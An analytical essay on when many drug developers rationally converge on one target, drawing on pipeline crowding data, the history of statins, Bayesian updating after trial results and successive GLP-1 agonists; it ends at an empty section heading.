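# When convergence on one drug target or research hypothesis is rational

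## Crowded drug classes and the argument from their success

In drug development, convergence means that many teams work on the same target or on the same hypothesis about a disease. A target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. Drugs that act on the same target in the same way form a class. Statins, for example, all block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. GLP-1 receptor agonists treat diabetes and obesity by activating the receptor for a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Checkpoint inhibitors, which lift a natural restraint on the immune system so that it can attack tumours, are usually considered one class too, although they act on several targets.

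All three attracted many competing companies and became some of the most useful drugs in medicine. Critics of the industry still call such crowding "herding" and consider it wasteful. The disagreement is about a general problem in research, which is whether a new team should pursue an idea that many capable teams already work on or try something else.

The first approved drug that works through a given target is first-in-class, and later ones are followers. A fast follower arrives within a few years of the first. Followers have become much faster. In *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who writes the blog LifeSciVC, cites figures from the trade association PhRMA showing that the average time for a class to reach three US approvals fell from about 15 years in 1990–2003 to about two years in 2013–2021.

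Before approval, a drug must pass laboratory and animal tests (the preclinical stage) and then three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 trials test mainly for harm, in 20 to 100 people (American Kidney Fund, *Phases of clinical trials*). Phase 2 trials determine the dose and test for an effect in people who have the disease (BrightFocus Foundation, *Phases of Clinical Trials*). Phase 3 trials are large and expensive, and are meant to establish whether the drug works well enough to justify its risks. They usually involve several hundred to about 3,000 people and last one to four years (Texas Woman's University, *Clinical Trials Phases*).

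Some outcomes take a long time to show up, so developers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as cholesterol level that stands in for an important outcome such as death. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate between 2010 and 2012, according to its *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*. The surrogate needs to predict the outcome well, since every team in a class may be relying on the same one.

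### How crowded the pipeline is

The most convenient count of drugs per target comes from *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* by L.E.K. Consulting, which advises drug companies. It uses Pharmaprojects, Citeline's commercial database of drugs in development. At the end of 2024, about 10,000 drugs with a known target were in preclinical or clinical work. They made up about 13,600 drug-target pairs, because a drug that acts on two proteins counts twice. Thirty-seven targets, about 2% of all targets, had 50 or more drugs each and accounted for about a quarter of the pairs. EGFR, a growth-signal receptor that many cancers depend on, and the GLP-1 receptor had 208 drugs each. PD-1, a checkpoint protein on immune cells, had 194, and PD-L1, the protein on tumour cells that binds to it, had 191. Of all targets, 83% had fewer than ten drugs.

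Over the same years, fewer new targets entered the pipeline. L.E.K. counts about 100 in 2015, about 110 in 2020 and about 30 in 2024. It attributes the fall to less willingness to take risks. Lack of money doesn't explain it, since the number of drugs in development nearly doubled over the decade and early-stage venture investment rose from about $4 billion a year to about $11 billion.

L.E.K. left out about 11,000 drugs for which the database gave no specific target, so its "quarter of the pipeline" is a quarter of roughly half the pipeline. Citeline's analyst, Lloyd (2026), also warns in *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* that the January 2025 data, which L.E.K. used, probably overstated the total because a rebuild of Citeline's systems had delayed the yearly removal of dormant projects, most of them preclinical. Lloyd counts 72 new targets in 2024, where L.E.K. counts about 30, but only 41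 in 2025, which he calls historically low. The two sources therefore agree that the number of new targets fell, but not on when or by how much. Lloyd also reports that the number of targets in active work reached a record 2,117 in January 2026. Companies seem to be concentrating on a few targets without abandoning the rest, while adding new ones more slowly.

### What counts as the same bet

Any such count depends heavily on how broadly the class is defined. In Lloyd's January 2026 data, 225 drugs block PD-1 and 259 act on it in some way. There are 929 immune checkpoint inhibitors of all kinds, and 3,954 drugs in immuno-oncology, which covers every drug that turns the immune system on a cancer. (Lloyd notes that the wider groups include some early projects about which companies have disclosed little.) Someone counting the rivals making the same bet as a company with a PD-1-blocking antibody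 could defend any of these figures, and the largest is more than seventeen times the smallest.

Changes in how drugs are classified also affect the counts. The number of drugs listed against DNA topoisomerase I, an enzyme that some cancer drugs block, rose from 56 to 209 in a single year, partly because Citeline added a category for the toxic payloads that certain antibodies carry into tumour cells.

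Counting drugs by target can understate convergence. The database lists PD-1 and PD-L1 as separate targets, but a drug against either one interrupts the same signal between tumour and immune cell, so both groups of drugs would fail if that signal did not matter. Teams can also converge without sharing a target, as when teams working on different molecules all rely on the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that the build-up of a protein fragment in the brain drives Alzheimer's disease.

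The target can also be too wide a unit. According to L.E.K., a new drug on an old target may differ from its predecessors by binding a different part of the protein, reaching the body by another route, suiting patients with a particular genetic profile, or treating a different disease. So 208 drugs on EGFR are not 208 copies of one drug, though L.E.K.'s list does not show how many are near-copies. In an earlier and much angrier post, *Cancer Drug Targets* (2012), Booth allowed that some preclinical projects on crowded cancer targets had a unique angle, such as hitting only the mutant form of a receptor, but guessed that most did not.

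One way to judge whether two projects are the same is to ask what single discovery would make both fail. If the target has no role in the disease, every drug aimed at it fails for that disease, but if one molecule is toxic to the liver, a rival with a different chemical structure may well survive. Two projects can therefore depend on the same biological hypothesis and still carry separate chemical risks. A statement that 200 teams are "doing the same thing" is hard to assess without knowing whether it refers to the biology or the chemistry.

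### Two meanings of herding

The word "herding" has a similar problem. In *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026) define it as five or more companies competing to develop drugs against an identical target. They apply the definition to TIGIT, a checkpoint protein, and no drug against it had been approved by November 2025. The definition has the advantage of being clear, and anyone with a database can use it.

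In a 2012 post, Booth counted about 990 active cancer programmes and found more than a fifth of them on just eight targets. He complained that companies choose familiar targets because doing so is safe for the people who decide. In his account, a head of research who proposes a familiar target looks prudent, anything novel gets a lower score in internal models, and nobody loses a job for producing too many candidates of the familiar kind. This is a claim about motives, and counting the companies in a class can't establish it.

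The number of companies pursuing a target also doesn't show whether the target is a good one. Well over five have pursued PD-1, which led to successful cancer drugs, and very likely at least five pursued IGF-1R, a growth-factor receptor that cancer researchers studied for years. Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, traced 16 drugs against IGF-1R through 183 trials with more than 12,000 patients, at an estimated cost above $1.6 billion. Regulators approved none of them for cancer. *Healthy Competition?*, a post on the website of the research marketplace Scientist.com, reports a *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* analysis of Pharmaprojects data in which 64% of proven targets were in the pipelines of five or more companies. If that figure is right, a funder who avoided targets with five or more companies would avoid nearly two thirds of the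 proven ones.

However, companies move into a target once somebody has proved it, so proven targets would be crowded even if crowding didn't help find them. That 64% therefore doesn't show that crowding leads to better targets.

Some economists use "herd" to describe firms that converge on the same approach without copying or timidity. *If You Had One Shot*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models firms that each choose which approach to a problem to try. A firm with one experiment picks the approach most likely to succeed, while a firm with several spreads them across approaches, because experiments within one approach tend to fail together. A market of many small firms therefore converges more than a market of a few large ones, even with the same total number of experiments. The paper's test on pharmaceutical data is consistent with this. One more experiment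 per firm, on average, raises the diversity of targets by over three standard deviations. In the model, each small firm makes a sensible choice for itself, but the industry may still try too few approaches to solve the problem.

Why teams converge on a target is therefore a separate question from whether their convergence is efficient. It seems best to reserve "herding" for joining because others have joined, or because joining is safe for one's reputation, and not because of one's own evidence. "Convergence" can then describe the crowd, whatever its cause. Convergence is efficient when the next team adds at least as much on the shared target as it would on the best alternative. By that standard, too many teams may converge even when each judges independently, and imitation may happen to produce about the right number.

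### The case for crowds and the case against

By 2025 Booth had come to defend crowded drug classes, or at least accept them. "No crowd, no drugs," he writes, and he calls crowding a feature of the system. His market argument is that no founder sets out to make the second-best drug in a class. Each has an idea for improving potency, delivery or dosing and finds investors who believe in it. Most of those investors lose money, but patients get a choice of several approved drugs, and insurers get some leverage over the price. He compares the result with ride-hailing, where more than 150 companies started around the world and a few big winners remain.

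Booth himself identifies differences that weaken the comparison with technology markets. In those markets, winners and losers often emerge within five years. Drug companies seldom test rival drugs against each other before approval, and a company may need five to ten years to find out that its product has no particular advantage. Meanwhile, surplus projects keep using up money and trial volunteers. Booth lists the harms: neglected diseases that go without funding, patients enrolled in trials of drugs unlikely to show any value, and good managers spread across too many similar companies. He thinks these are worth reducing but unlikely to go away in a free market. He says only that he would "like to believe" that patients benefit overall.

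L.E.K. disagrees and calls the concentration on familiar targets "inefficient capital deployment". It argues that technically strong programmes struggle to stand out, and that a company often learns whether its drug differs from the others only after paying for late-stage trials. About 55% of the 4,500 human proteins that a drug could plausibly act on have had no drug development at all. These points describe a crowded field fairly, but they don't yet show that it is inefficient, because an untouched protein may be a missed opportunity or may have nothing to do with any disease. L.E.K. accepts that not all of these proteins will prove viable but doesn't estimate how many would.

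Neither position includes the comparison that would settle the matter, between what another team adds to a crowded target and what it would add somewhere else. The successes are supposed to fill that gap. Statins, GLP-1 agonists and checkpoint inhibitors were crowded and did enormous good, the argument goes, so crowding on them was efficient. As it stands this doesn't follow. Most of the good might have come from the first two or three drugs, with the rest of the crowd adding little. The examples are also winners picked in hindsight, and IGF-1R had a crowd too. To reach its conclusion the argument needs four premises:

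1. Developers had good evidence that the target worked when they joined.
2. Followers improved on the first drug.
3. Parallel attempts insured against one another's failure, or taught one another something.
4. The same effort would not have done more elsewhere.

A claim about what developers knew has to be true of the time when they committed to a drug, and approval dates can mislead about this. If a class now gets three approvals in about two years, and each drug takes many years to develop, the second and third companies must have started long before regulators approved the first drug, so they can't have been relying on its success in the market. They may have had other good evidence, from genetics or early trials, but anyone making the argument has to show what it was.

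Even in 2012, Booth partly accepted the case for followers and parallel attempts. He wrote that later molecules can avoid the faults of earlier ones, and noted that the statin Lipitor was fifth to market and the arthritis drug Humira third. Several chemically different attempts are useful in case one proves toxic, and different patients may respond to different drugs. But he questioned whether any of this could justify 29 clinical and 31 preclinical programmes on EGFR, years after the first drugs against it had reached patients. If a fifth drug beats the first four, that is a good reason to have had a fifth team, but very little evidence that a sixtieth is worthwhile.

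The argument depends most on evidence about effort elsewhere, which is the hardest to get. The other three premises give reasons to think that a team working on the shared target adds something. Efficiency also requires that the team add at least as much there as it would on the best alternative, and nobody observes what the alternative would have produced. The number of alternatives is uncertain too. L.E.K. works with 4,500 druggable proteins, while Lloyd cites an estimate of around 10,000 druggable targets. Even when Booth was most critical of crowding, he thought that big programmes on totally unvalidated targets would be a huge waste of time and money. His alternative was a new target already supported by some evidence, from human genetics or from several unrelated compounds that produce the same effect in animals, with money released gradually as that evidence improved.

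## Validation: what shows that a target works, and the case of statins

The argument from successful crowded classes holds only if developers already had good evidence that a target worked when they committed to it. Evidence validates a target if the result would probably have been different had the target been wrong. Much of what a company learns early about a drug doesn't meet this standard. For example, a molecule that blocks an enzyme in a dish will do so whether or not the enzyme has anything to do with the disease.

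The developers of a cholesterol drug, for example, had to show that acting on the target lowers cholesterol in people and that lowering it in this way prevents heart attacks and deaths. A trial can prove that a drug lowers cholesterol without showing whether anyone lives longer.

### Grades of evidence

Cell and animal experiments give the weakest evidence that a target works. They can show cheaply that a molecule reaches its target and has some effect. But nearly every drug that enters human trials has done well in these experiments, and only about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. Lack of effect in patients caused roughly 50–60% of failures in phases 2 and 3 between 2008 and 2015, so good results in animals must be common among drugs that don't work. Bad results can also mislead. The first statin, for example, had almost no effect in rats.

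Human genetics provides better evidence because it concerns the human disease directly. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes the gene's protein more or less active. If they get a disease more or less often than other people, the protein probably contributes to it, and a drug that acts on the protein may change the risk. However, a lifetime with a variant differs from a few years on a drug, and researchers can't always tell which gene a variant affects.

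A trial with a surrogate endpoint tests a drug in patients, often within months. It is excellent evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, but it doesn't test whether patients benefit.

The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials that measure hard outcomes, such as heart attacks and deaths. These trials need thousands of patients and several years, and they test the target only indirectly, through a drug. If more patients die on the drug, the target may be a bad one, or that molecule may cause harm unrelated to the target.

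This ranking is rough, because one kind of evidence can supply what another lacks. Genetics can show that a lifelong difference in cholesterol changes the risk of heart disease, and a short trial can show that a drug changes cholesterol. Together they come fairly close to an outcome trial, though they can't rule out that the drug does harm in some other way. Statin developers had about this much evidence by the mid-1980s.

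### How much genetics and precedent help

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) measured how much more often drug programs succeed when they have genetic support. They used 29,476 target-disease pairs from Pharmaprojects, the database used to count crowded targets. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Among pairs that reached human trials, those with support were 2.6 times as likely as those without to get from phase 1 to the market. For Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause, the ratio was 3.7. Most of the advantage appeared in phases 2 and 3, where trials test whether the drug works.

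A ratio of 2.6 is large, but few programmes succeed overall. If 10% of all programmes succeed and about 7% have genetic support, the ratio implies success rates of about 23% with support and 9% without, so about three quarters of the supported programmes would still fail.

The figure also applies only to targets that companies had already chosen to take into trials. A gene picked from a list of genetic associations is much less likely to lead to a drug. Minikel and colleagues give the example of type 2 diabetes, where four of the 19 genes with Mendelian links to the disease are targets of marketed drugs. Genome-wide studies, which compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease, had linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes, but only three of those without a Mendelian link were targets of marketed drugs.

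Another problem is that researchers found most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* raises the possibility that a successful drug prompts genetic research on its target, which would make genetic evidence look more predictive than it is. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicts later successes and found that it does for Mendelian links. The advantage from genome-wide studies is probably real too, but estimates of its size are less reliable.

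Genetic evidence doesn't seem to explain where companies crowd. Only 4.8% of the pairings in active clinical trials had inherited genetic support, against 4.2% of those that companies had dropped. (These figures leave out mutations that arise in tumours, which matter a great deal in cancer, where many of the most crowded targets are.)

The other common reason for confidence in a target is that a drug against it has already succeeded. The Cortellis database of drug projects gives some idea of how much this helps. Between 1996 and 2016, it covered 2,414 pairings of a mechanism with a disease in which at least one drug had reached an application for approval. Companies had completed 6,262 projects on these pairings, and 63% had succeeded. This rate is inflated because a pairing is included only if it has had a success. Excluding one success per pairing lowers the rate to 39%.

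For mechanisms without a precedent, the comparable rate is at most 18%. This counts 2,414 first successes and 11,153 projects that companies abandoned on pairings where nothing had succeeded. The real gap between the two rates is probably wider, because some failures on the successful pairings must have come before the first success. An earlier success on the same mechanism therefore seems to at least double a project's chances. These rates include projects that ended before human trials, so they aren't comparable with the 10% for clinical programmes.

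Even when a mechanism is proven, it can be very hard to make a drug that targets it. Of 24 completed projects on renin inhibitors for high blood pressure, one succeeded. Of 49 on inhibitors of a polymerase that the hepatitis C virus needs to copy itself, two succeeded, and one of those drugs, sofosbuvir, transformed treatment of the disease. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) found that drug candidates chemically unlike any earlier molecule are significantly less likely to reach the market.

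### Statins, by what developers knew at the time

The idea that cholesterol causes heart disease long predates any good drug for testing it. *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part V* (Steinberg, 2006) dates the evidence back to 1913, when the pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow fed cholesterol to rabbits. Large population studies later found that people with higher blood cholesterol had more heart attacks, but the association could have had other explanations.

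Inherited high cholesterol was harder to dismiss. In 1938 Carl Müller described families in which very high cholesterol and early heart disease occurred together. According to the review *Regulation of cholesterol homeostasis in health and diseases*, people with one faulty copy of the gene usually have their first heart attack between 35 and 60, and people with two can have one at age five. In work that began in 1973, Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein found the mechanism. Cells take up LDL, the particle that carries most of the cholesterol in the blood, through a receptor on their surface. Patients with the severe form lack these receptors, as Brown and Goldstein recall in *How the JCI’s most-cited paper sparked the field of lipoprotein research*. LDL then builds up in their blood from birth. The condition is therefore close to an experiment that raises LDL and leaves most other things unchanged.

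In the same year Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, isolated compactin, the first statin, from a mould. *From Fleming to Endo* (Chester and El Guindy, 2021) reports that compactin lowered cholesterol in rats for only a few hours, and that it took two more years to find out that the rats' livers were compensating by making extra enzyme. Other animals responded better. *Akira Endo*, a biographical article, reports that in Japanese trials in 1978 compactin lowered patients' cholesterol by 20–40% without serious side effects. Sankyo then abandoned it because dogs on very high doses had developed lymphomas.

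By this time Merck had its own statin. Roy Vagelos, then its chief scientist, had been visiting Japan since 1975 to learn about Endo's work, and in September 1978 Merck's researchers isolated lovastatin from a different mould. Endo, who had left Sankyo, found the same compound two months later. Merck began trials but stopped them when it heard rumours of the tumours in dogs. This was reasonable because lovastatin closely resembled compactin and blocked the same enzyme, so it was likely to share the problem whether the molecule or the target was the cause.

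The general outlook was also poor. Junod (2007), the FDA's historian, recounts in *Statins* that a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, an older drug for lowering blood fats, had just found more deaths on the drug than on placebo. Scott Grundy, a physician who later tested lovastatin, recalled that in 1982 treatment to lower LDL still depended on "a conjecture".

Interest returned in stages. In early 1981 researchers found that lovastatin increases the number of LDL receptors in the livers of animals, which helps the liver clear more LDL from the blood. This linked the drug to the inherited disease, because patients with that disease lack these receptors. In July 1982, with the FDA's agreement, Merck supplied lovastatin to Grundy and other academic physicians for patients with severe high cholesterol that other treatments had failed to control, and the patients' LDL fell sharply.

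The results of a randomised trial in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol came out in January 1984. Over an average of 7.4 years, the men who took cholestyramine, which stops the gut from reabsorbing cholesterol, had 19% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths. Because cholestyramine works differently from a statin, the trial was evidence for the surrogate but not for the statin target. Merck applied to start its own trials two months after the results came out. NDHI's *Medical Innovation*, a short history of the drug, reports that long-term studies in dogs found no tumours. The FDA approved lovastatin in 1987, nine months after Merck applied for approval, because it lowered LDL.

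In 1994, the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (4S) became the first trial to show that a statin saves lives. Its investigators gave simvastatin or placebo to 4,444 patients who had high cholesterol and either angina or a past heart attack. Over a median of 5.4 years, 256 patients (11.5%) died on placebo and 182 (8.2%) on simvastatin. Simvastatin reduced the risk of death by 30% (95% confidence interval 15–42%). According to Wiki Journal Club, a site that summarises clinical trials, the investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit was so clear.

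Simvastatin, the drug in this trial, was itself a follower. It was Merck's second statin, and its outcome trial started in 1988, so Merck had committed to it well before anyone knew that statins prolong life. Pravastatin and fluvastatin, from other companies, also won US approval before 4S reported. Their developers knew that statins lower LDL in people, that inherited high LDL causes early heart disease, and, from 1984, that lowering LDL with a non-statin drug prevents heart attacks. They did not yet have proof that statins caused no harm large enough to cancel the benefit.

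Clofibrate shows that this gap was real, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib shows that the success of statins didn't close it for other mechanisms. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between LDL and HDL, or "good" cholesterol. It raised HDL and lowered LDL, which by then had an excellent record as a surrogate for patient benefit with statins. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a large trial because more patients had died on torcetrapib than in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, so the deaths may have had little to do with CETP. Even so, a team that relied on the fall in LDL would have wrongly predicted that the drug would help patients.

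### How far one result should move belief

Evidence like this accumulates, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each result should change a team's confidence. Suppose that a team gives a target a 30% chance of being valid before any trial. If the target is valid, a trial succeeds half the time, because the molecule may be toxic, the dose too low or the patients the wrong ones. If it isn't valid, a trial still succeeds 2.5% of the time by luck, which is about what the usual statistical threshold allows. The other two numbers are invented for illustration. After one success, the probability that the target is valid is

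(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.025) = 0.150 / 0.1675 ≈ 0.90.

After one failure it is

(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.975) = 0.150 / 0.8325 ≈ 0.18.

If the trials are independent, the 0.5 and the 0.975 are each raised to the power of the number of failures in a row.

| Results so far | Probability that the target is valid | Chance that the next trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
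| One success | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| One failure | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Four independent failures | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A success changes belief much more than a failure does, because a bad target almost never produces a success, while a good one fails half the time. A success multiplies the odds that the target is good by 20, and a failure roughly halves them.

This is why a team can rationally persist after a failure. With the probability at 0.18, there is still a 9% chance that the target is valid and the next trial succeeds. That is enough to justify the trial if a working drug is worth 15 times the trial's cost. A second independent failure lowers the chance to about 5%, which is too low to justify another trial for a drug of the same value. If the drug were worth 100 times the cost of the trial, the team could justify going on even after four failures. But a success at that point would more likely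 than not be luck, so the team should want to see it repeated before building on it.

The drop to 0.03 depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose instead that a valid target has a 40% chance of facing an obstacle that defeats every team, such as the lack of a molecule that is strong enough at a dose patients can tolerate. Without the obstacle, each trial has a five-in-six chance of success. A single trial on a valid target still has a 50% chance of success, and one failure still lowers belief to 0.18. But after four failures belief is about 0.16, not 0.03. Once one team has failed, the others are mostly running into the same obstacle, so they learn little about whether the target matters in the disease.

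Cholesterol treatments before statins probably gave poor results because they were too weak. Seidah (2026), in *Is FH a curable disease?*, notes that they generally cut LDL by less than 20%. If weakness was the reason, one more weak drug with poor results was only slight evidence against the cholesterol hypothesis. Likewise, by 2016 companies had given up on 28 projects that aimed to treat atherosclerosis, the hardening of the arteries, by blocking an enzyme called ACAT, and none had produced an approved drug. How strongly this counts against ACAT as a target depends on how many of the projects failed for separate reasons, and some may have ended for commercial ones.

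Successes can also share a cause. If a statin would lower LDL whether or not lower LDL saves lives, then a fall in LDL is not evidence that lower LDL saves lives. The LDL reductions from the second, third and fourth statins strengthened the evidence that blocking the enzyme lowers LDL, which nobody doubted by then, but they did not help show whether lowering LDL saves lives, the question that 4S answered.

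### What followers could have known

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group in Boston, has repeatedly found that companies developing drugs in the same class are mostly racing one another. Critics of follower drugs often assume instead that companies wait for the first drug to succeed and then copy it. But the time the first drug in a new class had the market to itself fell from a median of 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s, which leaves little time for copying. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) concluded that companies were mostly racing, and *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) reached the same conclusion from patent and development histories covering five decades.

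*Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2015) reports a newer Tufts analysis of 40 drug classes. For 2005–2011, by the time the FDA approved the first drug in a class, 90% of the later drugs had begun phase 1 or their developers had filed to begin human testing, 83% had begun phase 2, and all had a patent filing somewhere in the world.

These figures are a serious objection to the idea that followers joined because someone had shown that the target worked. The industry has an interest in this finding because it makes follower drugs look less like copies. Drug companies help to fund the Tufts centre, and their trade association, PhRMA, paid for part of the 2011 study. But patent and trial dates are fairly easy to check, so the funding is not a strong reason to doubt the figures.

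The bigger weakness is that the 90% covers only followers that had reached the market when Tufts did the analysis. If a class opened in 2008, a company that started work after the first approval had at most seven years to get its own drug approved before the results came out in 2015, and few companies are that fast. The count therefore leaves out most slow imitators and every project that failed. There may be many of these, judging by how crowded EGFR still is. The Tufts result is good evidence that drugs which arrive soon after the first are racers, but weak evidence about the other companies working on the same target.

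Defenders of crowded classes can also reply that validation often comes well before approval, as it did with statins. A company that began work on a statin in 1985 would count as a racer, because lovastatin was not yet approved. But it could already draw on the results in Japanese and American patients, the evidence from the inherited disease and the 1984 trial. A company that began in 1979 was in a much weaker position. It had the evidence from the inherited disease and the Japanese results, but it also had to weigh the clofibrate deaths and the rumours about dogs. Merck, which knew as much as anyone outside Sankyo, soon stopped.

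The reply doesn't automatically apply to other classes. Joseph DiMasi, who led the Tufts work, observed that the first drug to win approval had often entered development later than its rivals. The company that starts first has no earlier drug's trials to learn from. It can use human genetic evidence if there is any, but most target-disease pairs still have no inherited genetic support, and the company may then have little evidence beyond studies in cells and animals. To judge whether followers in a class had good evidence, one would need to know when each company committed and what human results existed by then. The Tufts count includes trial and patent dates, but not the evidence behind the decisions.

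## Follower improvement: what later drugs added, and the case of GLP-1 agonists

A company can have excellent evidence for joining a drug class and still give patients nothing new if its drug only repeats what the first one did. So the argument from successful classes also depends on followers having improved on the first drug. Followers account for a large part of the industry's work. Of the 259 newly approved agents that Swinney (2011) examined, only 75 were first-in-class drugs with a new mechanism.

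A follower can offer a stronger effect, better safety, easier use or a lower price. Drug Hunter's *Ten Examples of Best-in-Class Drugs* lists three drugs for stronger effect, three for better safety and four for easier use, and leaves out price. Each kind of improvement needs its own evidence. Researchers have to test two drugs in comparable patients to learn which has the stronger effect. Rare harms may appear only after many thousands of people have taken a drug. Ease of use matters most where patients tend to stop treatment. About two in three people who take GLP-1 drugs to lose weight quit within a year, according to a study that Alltucker cites in *Novo to cut Ozempic and Wegovy prices amid intense competition*. Price depends as much on buyers and competitors as on the drug itself.

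A follower drug's contribution is how much it improves on the best drug patients could already get. Most trials compare it with placebo instead, which makes that contribution look larger than it is.

### From exenatide to tirzepatide

Successive GLP-1 agonists became easier to use and stronger while acting on the same receptor. The natural hormone GLP-1 prompts the pancreas to release insulin and reduces appetite, but the body destroys it within minutes, so developers first had to find something that lasted longer. Exenatide, which reached the US market in 2005 as a treatment for type 2 diabetes, needed two injections a day, and patients typically lost only a few kilograms. Novo Nordisk's liraglutide needed one injection a day and was later approved for obesity as well, though patients lost on average less than a tenth of their weight. Semaglutide, from the same company, needs one injection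 a week and causes clearly more weight loss.

Eli Lilly's tirzepatide is also a weekly injection, but it activates the receptors for two gut hormones, GLP-1 and GIP. The review *Pharmacotherapy for chronic obesity management* describes SURMOUNT-1, a trial in 2,539 people without diabetes. Over 72 weeks, patients on the highest dose lost an average of 20.9% of their weight, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

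Ranking drugs by figures like these from separate trials can be misleading, because the results depend heavily on who takes part. *The Role of Lifestyle Modification with Second-Generation Anti-obesity Medications* reports that the same dose of tirzepatide reduced body weight by only 14.7% in SURMOUNT-2, whose participants had type 2 diabetes. Comparing that figure with one from a semaglutide trial in people without diabetes could easily make the two drugs look about equally effective.

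Aronne, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide as Compared with Semaglutide for the Treatment of Obesity*, avoided this problem by comparing the drugs directly. In their trial, SURMOUNT-5, they randomly assigned 751 adults with obesity but without diabetes to one drug or the other, at the highest dose each patient could tolerate. After 72 weeks, patients on tirzepatide had lost 20.2% of their weight (95% confidence interval 19.1–21.4%) and patients on semaglutide 13.7% (12.6–14.9%). The American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-5* (2025) gives the losses as 22.8 kg and 15.0 kg. Gut side effects led 2.7% of patients to stop tirzepatide and 5.6% to stop semaglutide, so tirzepatide also seems to have been easier to tolerate. Serious adverse events were slightly more common on tirzepatide, by only a handful of patients.

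Eli Lilly paid for the trial, and everyone in it knew which drug they were taking. Knowing this could affect how strictly people diet or how readily they blame the drug for nausea, but it's hard to see how it could produce a gap of 6.5 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that weight is a surrogate endpoint, so the result doesn't show whether patients on tirzepatide have fewer heart attacks or live longer than patients on semaglutide.

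Semaglutide produced about two thirds as much weight loss as tirzepatide. For a patient who would otherwise have taken semaglutide, tirzepatide therefore added 6.5 of its 20.2 percentage points of weight loss.

### The class in late 2026

The strongest candidate is now retatrutide, also from Eli Lilly, which activates the glucagon receptor as well as the GLP-1 and GIP receptors. BioSpace's *Lilly preps FDA run for ‘triple-G’ weight loss drug* reports that people without diabetes lost 28.3% of their weight on the highest dose over 80 weeks, compared with 2.2% on placebo. Lilly expects to apply for approval in the first quarter of 2027.

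In October 2026 Eli Lilly announced a direct comparison of retatrutide with Ozempic, the brand of semaglutide for diabetes. *Lilly's retatrutide delivered greater A1C reduction* reports that patients with type 2 diabetes lost 20.9% of their weight on the highest dose of retatrutide and 9.4% on the highest approved dose of Ozempic. Side effects were also more common on that dose of retatrutide. They led 7.9% of patients to stop treatment, compared with 2.7% on Ozempic, and abnormal skin sensations were more than twice as common.

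Semaglutide was the easier comparison, since tirzepatide had already outperformed it. Lilly is still running a trial of retatrutide against tirzepatide, and until the results are out, nobody can say with much precision how much retatrutide improves on the best drug on the market.

There is even less evidence on heart disease. Eli Lilly's *Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide, successful in two additional Phase 3 obesity trials* (2026) covers a trial in people with severe obesity and established cardiovascular disease. On a broad measure that included heart failure and procedures to reopen arteries, the risk was 18% lower on retatrutide than on placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 22% higher. On a narrower measure of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, the estimated risk was higher on retatrutide, with an even wider interval. There were too few events to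 draw a conclusion from either measure.

Orforglipron is more convenient than the injections, though weaker than the best of them. It acts only on the GLP-1 receptor and is a pill that patients can take at any time of day, with or without food. The FDA approved it in April 2026 under the name Foundayo. Eli Lilly's *Foundayo™ (orforglipron), Lilly's new oral GLP-1 pill for weight loss, now available* (2026) reports that average weight loss at the highest dose was 12.4% for patients who stayed on treatment and 11.1% for all patients, including those who stopped. (Lilly's figures from the comparison with Ozempic also estimate the effect of staying on the drug, which is the more flattering measure.) Someone who refuses injections, or would soon give them up, may do better on orforglipron.

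Other followers failed. Pfizer abandoned danuglipron, another pill for the GLP-1 receptor, in 2025 after a trial participant showed signs of a possible liver injury from the drug. Novo Nordisk's CagriSema, which combines semaglutide with a second appetite-reducing drug, works and might have been the best drug available a few years earlier, but patients in a head-to-head trial lost less weight on it than on tirzepatide. Novo's shares fell 16% on the day it announced the result.

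### Later statins, better and worse

Statins are a harder test, because doctors can judge them by deaths and heart attacks. After the 4S trial showed in 1994 that simvastatin saves lives, a new statin had to compete with drugs that already worked very well. Atorvastatin (Lipitor) competed by lowering LDL cholesterol further. In the PROVE-IT trial, patients recently hospitalized for a heart attack or unstable angina took a high dose of atorvastatin or a standard dose of pravastatin. The atorvastatin group had fewer deaths and major cardiovascular events, even though the maker of pravastatin had paid for the trial.

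PROVE-IT compared two doses as well as two molecules, so it is better evidence that lowering LDL further helps than that atorvastatin has any unique benefit. But pravastatin can't lower LDL that far at any approved dose, so doctors needed a stronger statin than the first drugs in the class to treat patients this intensively.

Cerivastatin also lowered LDL effectively, but Bayer withdrew it in 2001 after patients died of rhabdomyolysis, muscle breakdown that can destroy the kidneys. Every statin carries a small risk of rhabdomyolysis, but cerivastatin's was far higher. Since safer statins were already on the market, many of the patients who died would probably have been better off had Bayer never developed it. A later drug can leave patients worse off than existing drugs would, and measuring a surrogate shared by the whole class, such as LDL reduction, won't detect this.

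### Why more attempts help less and less

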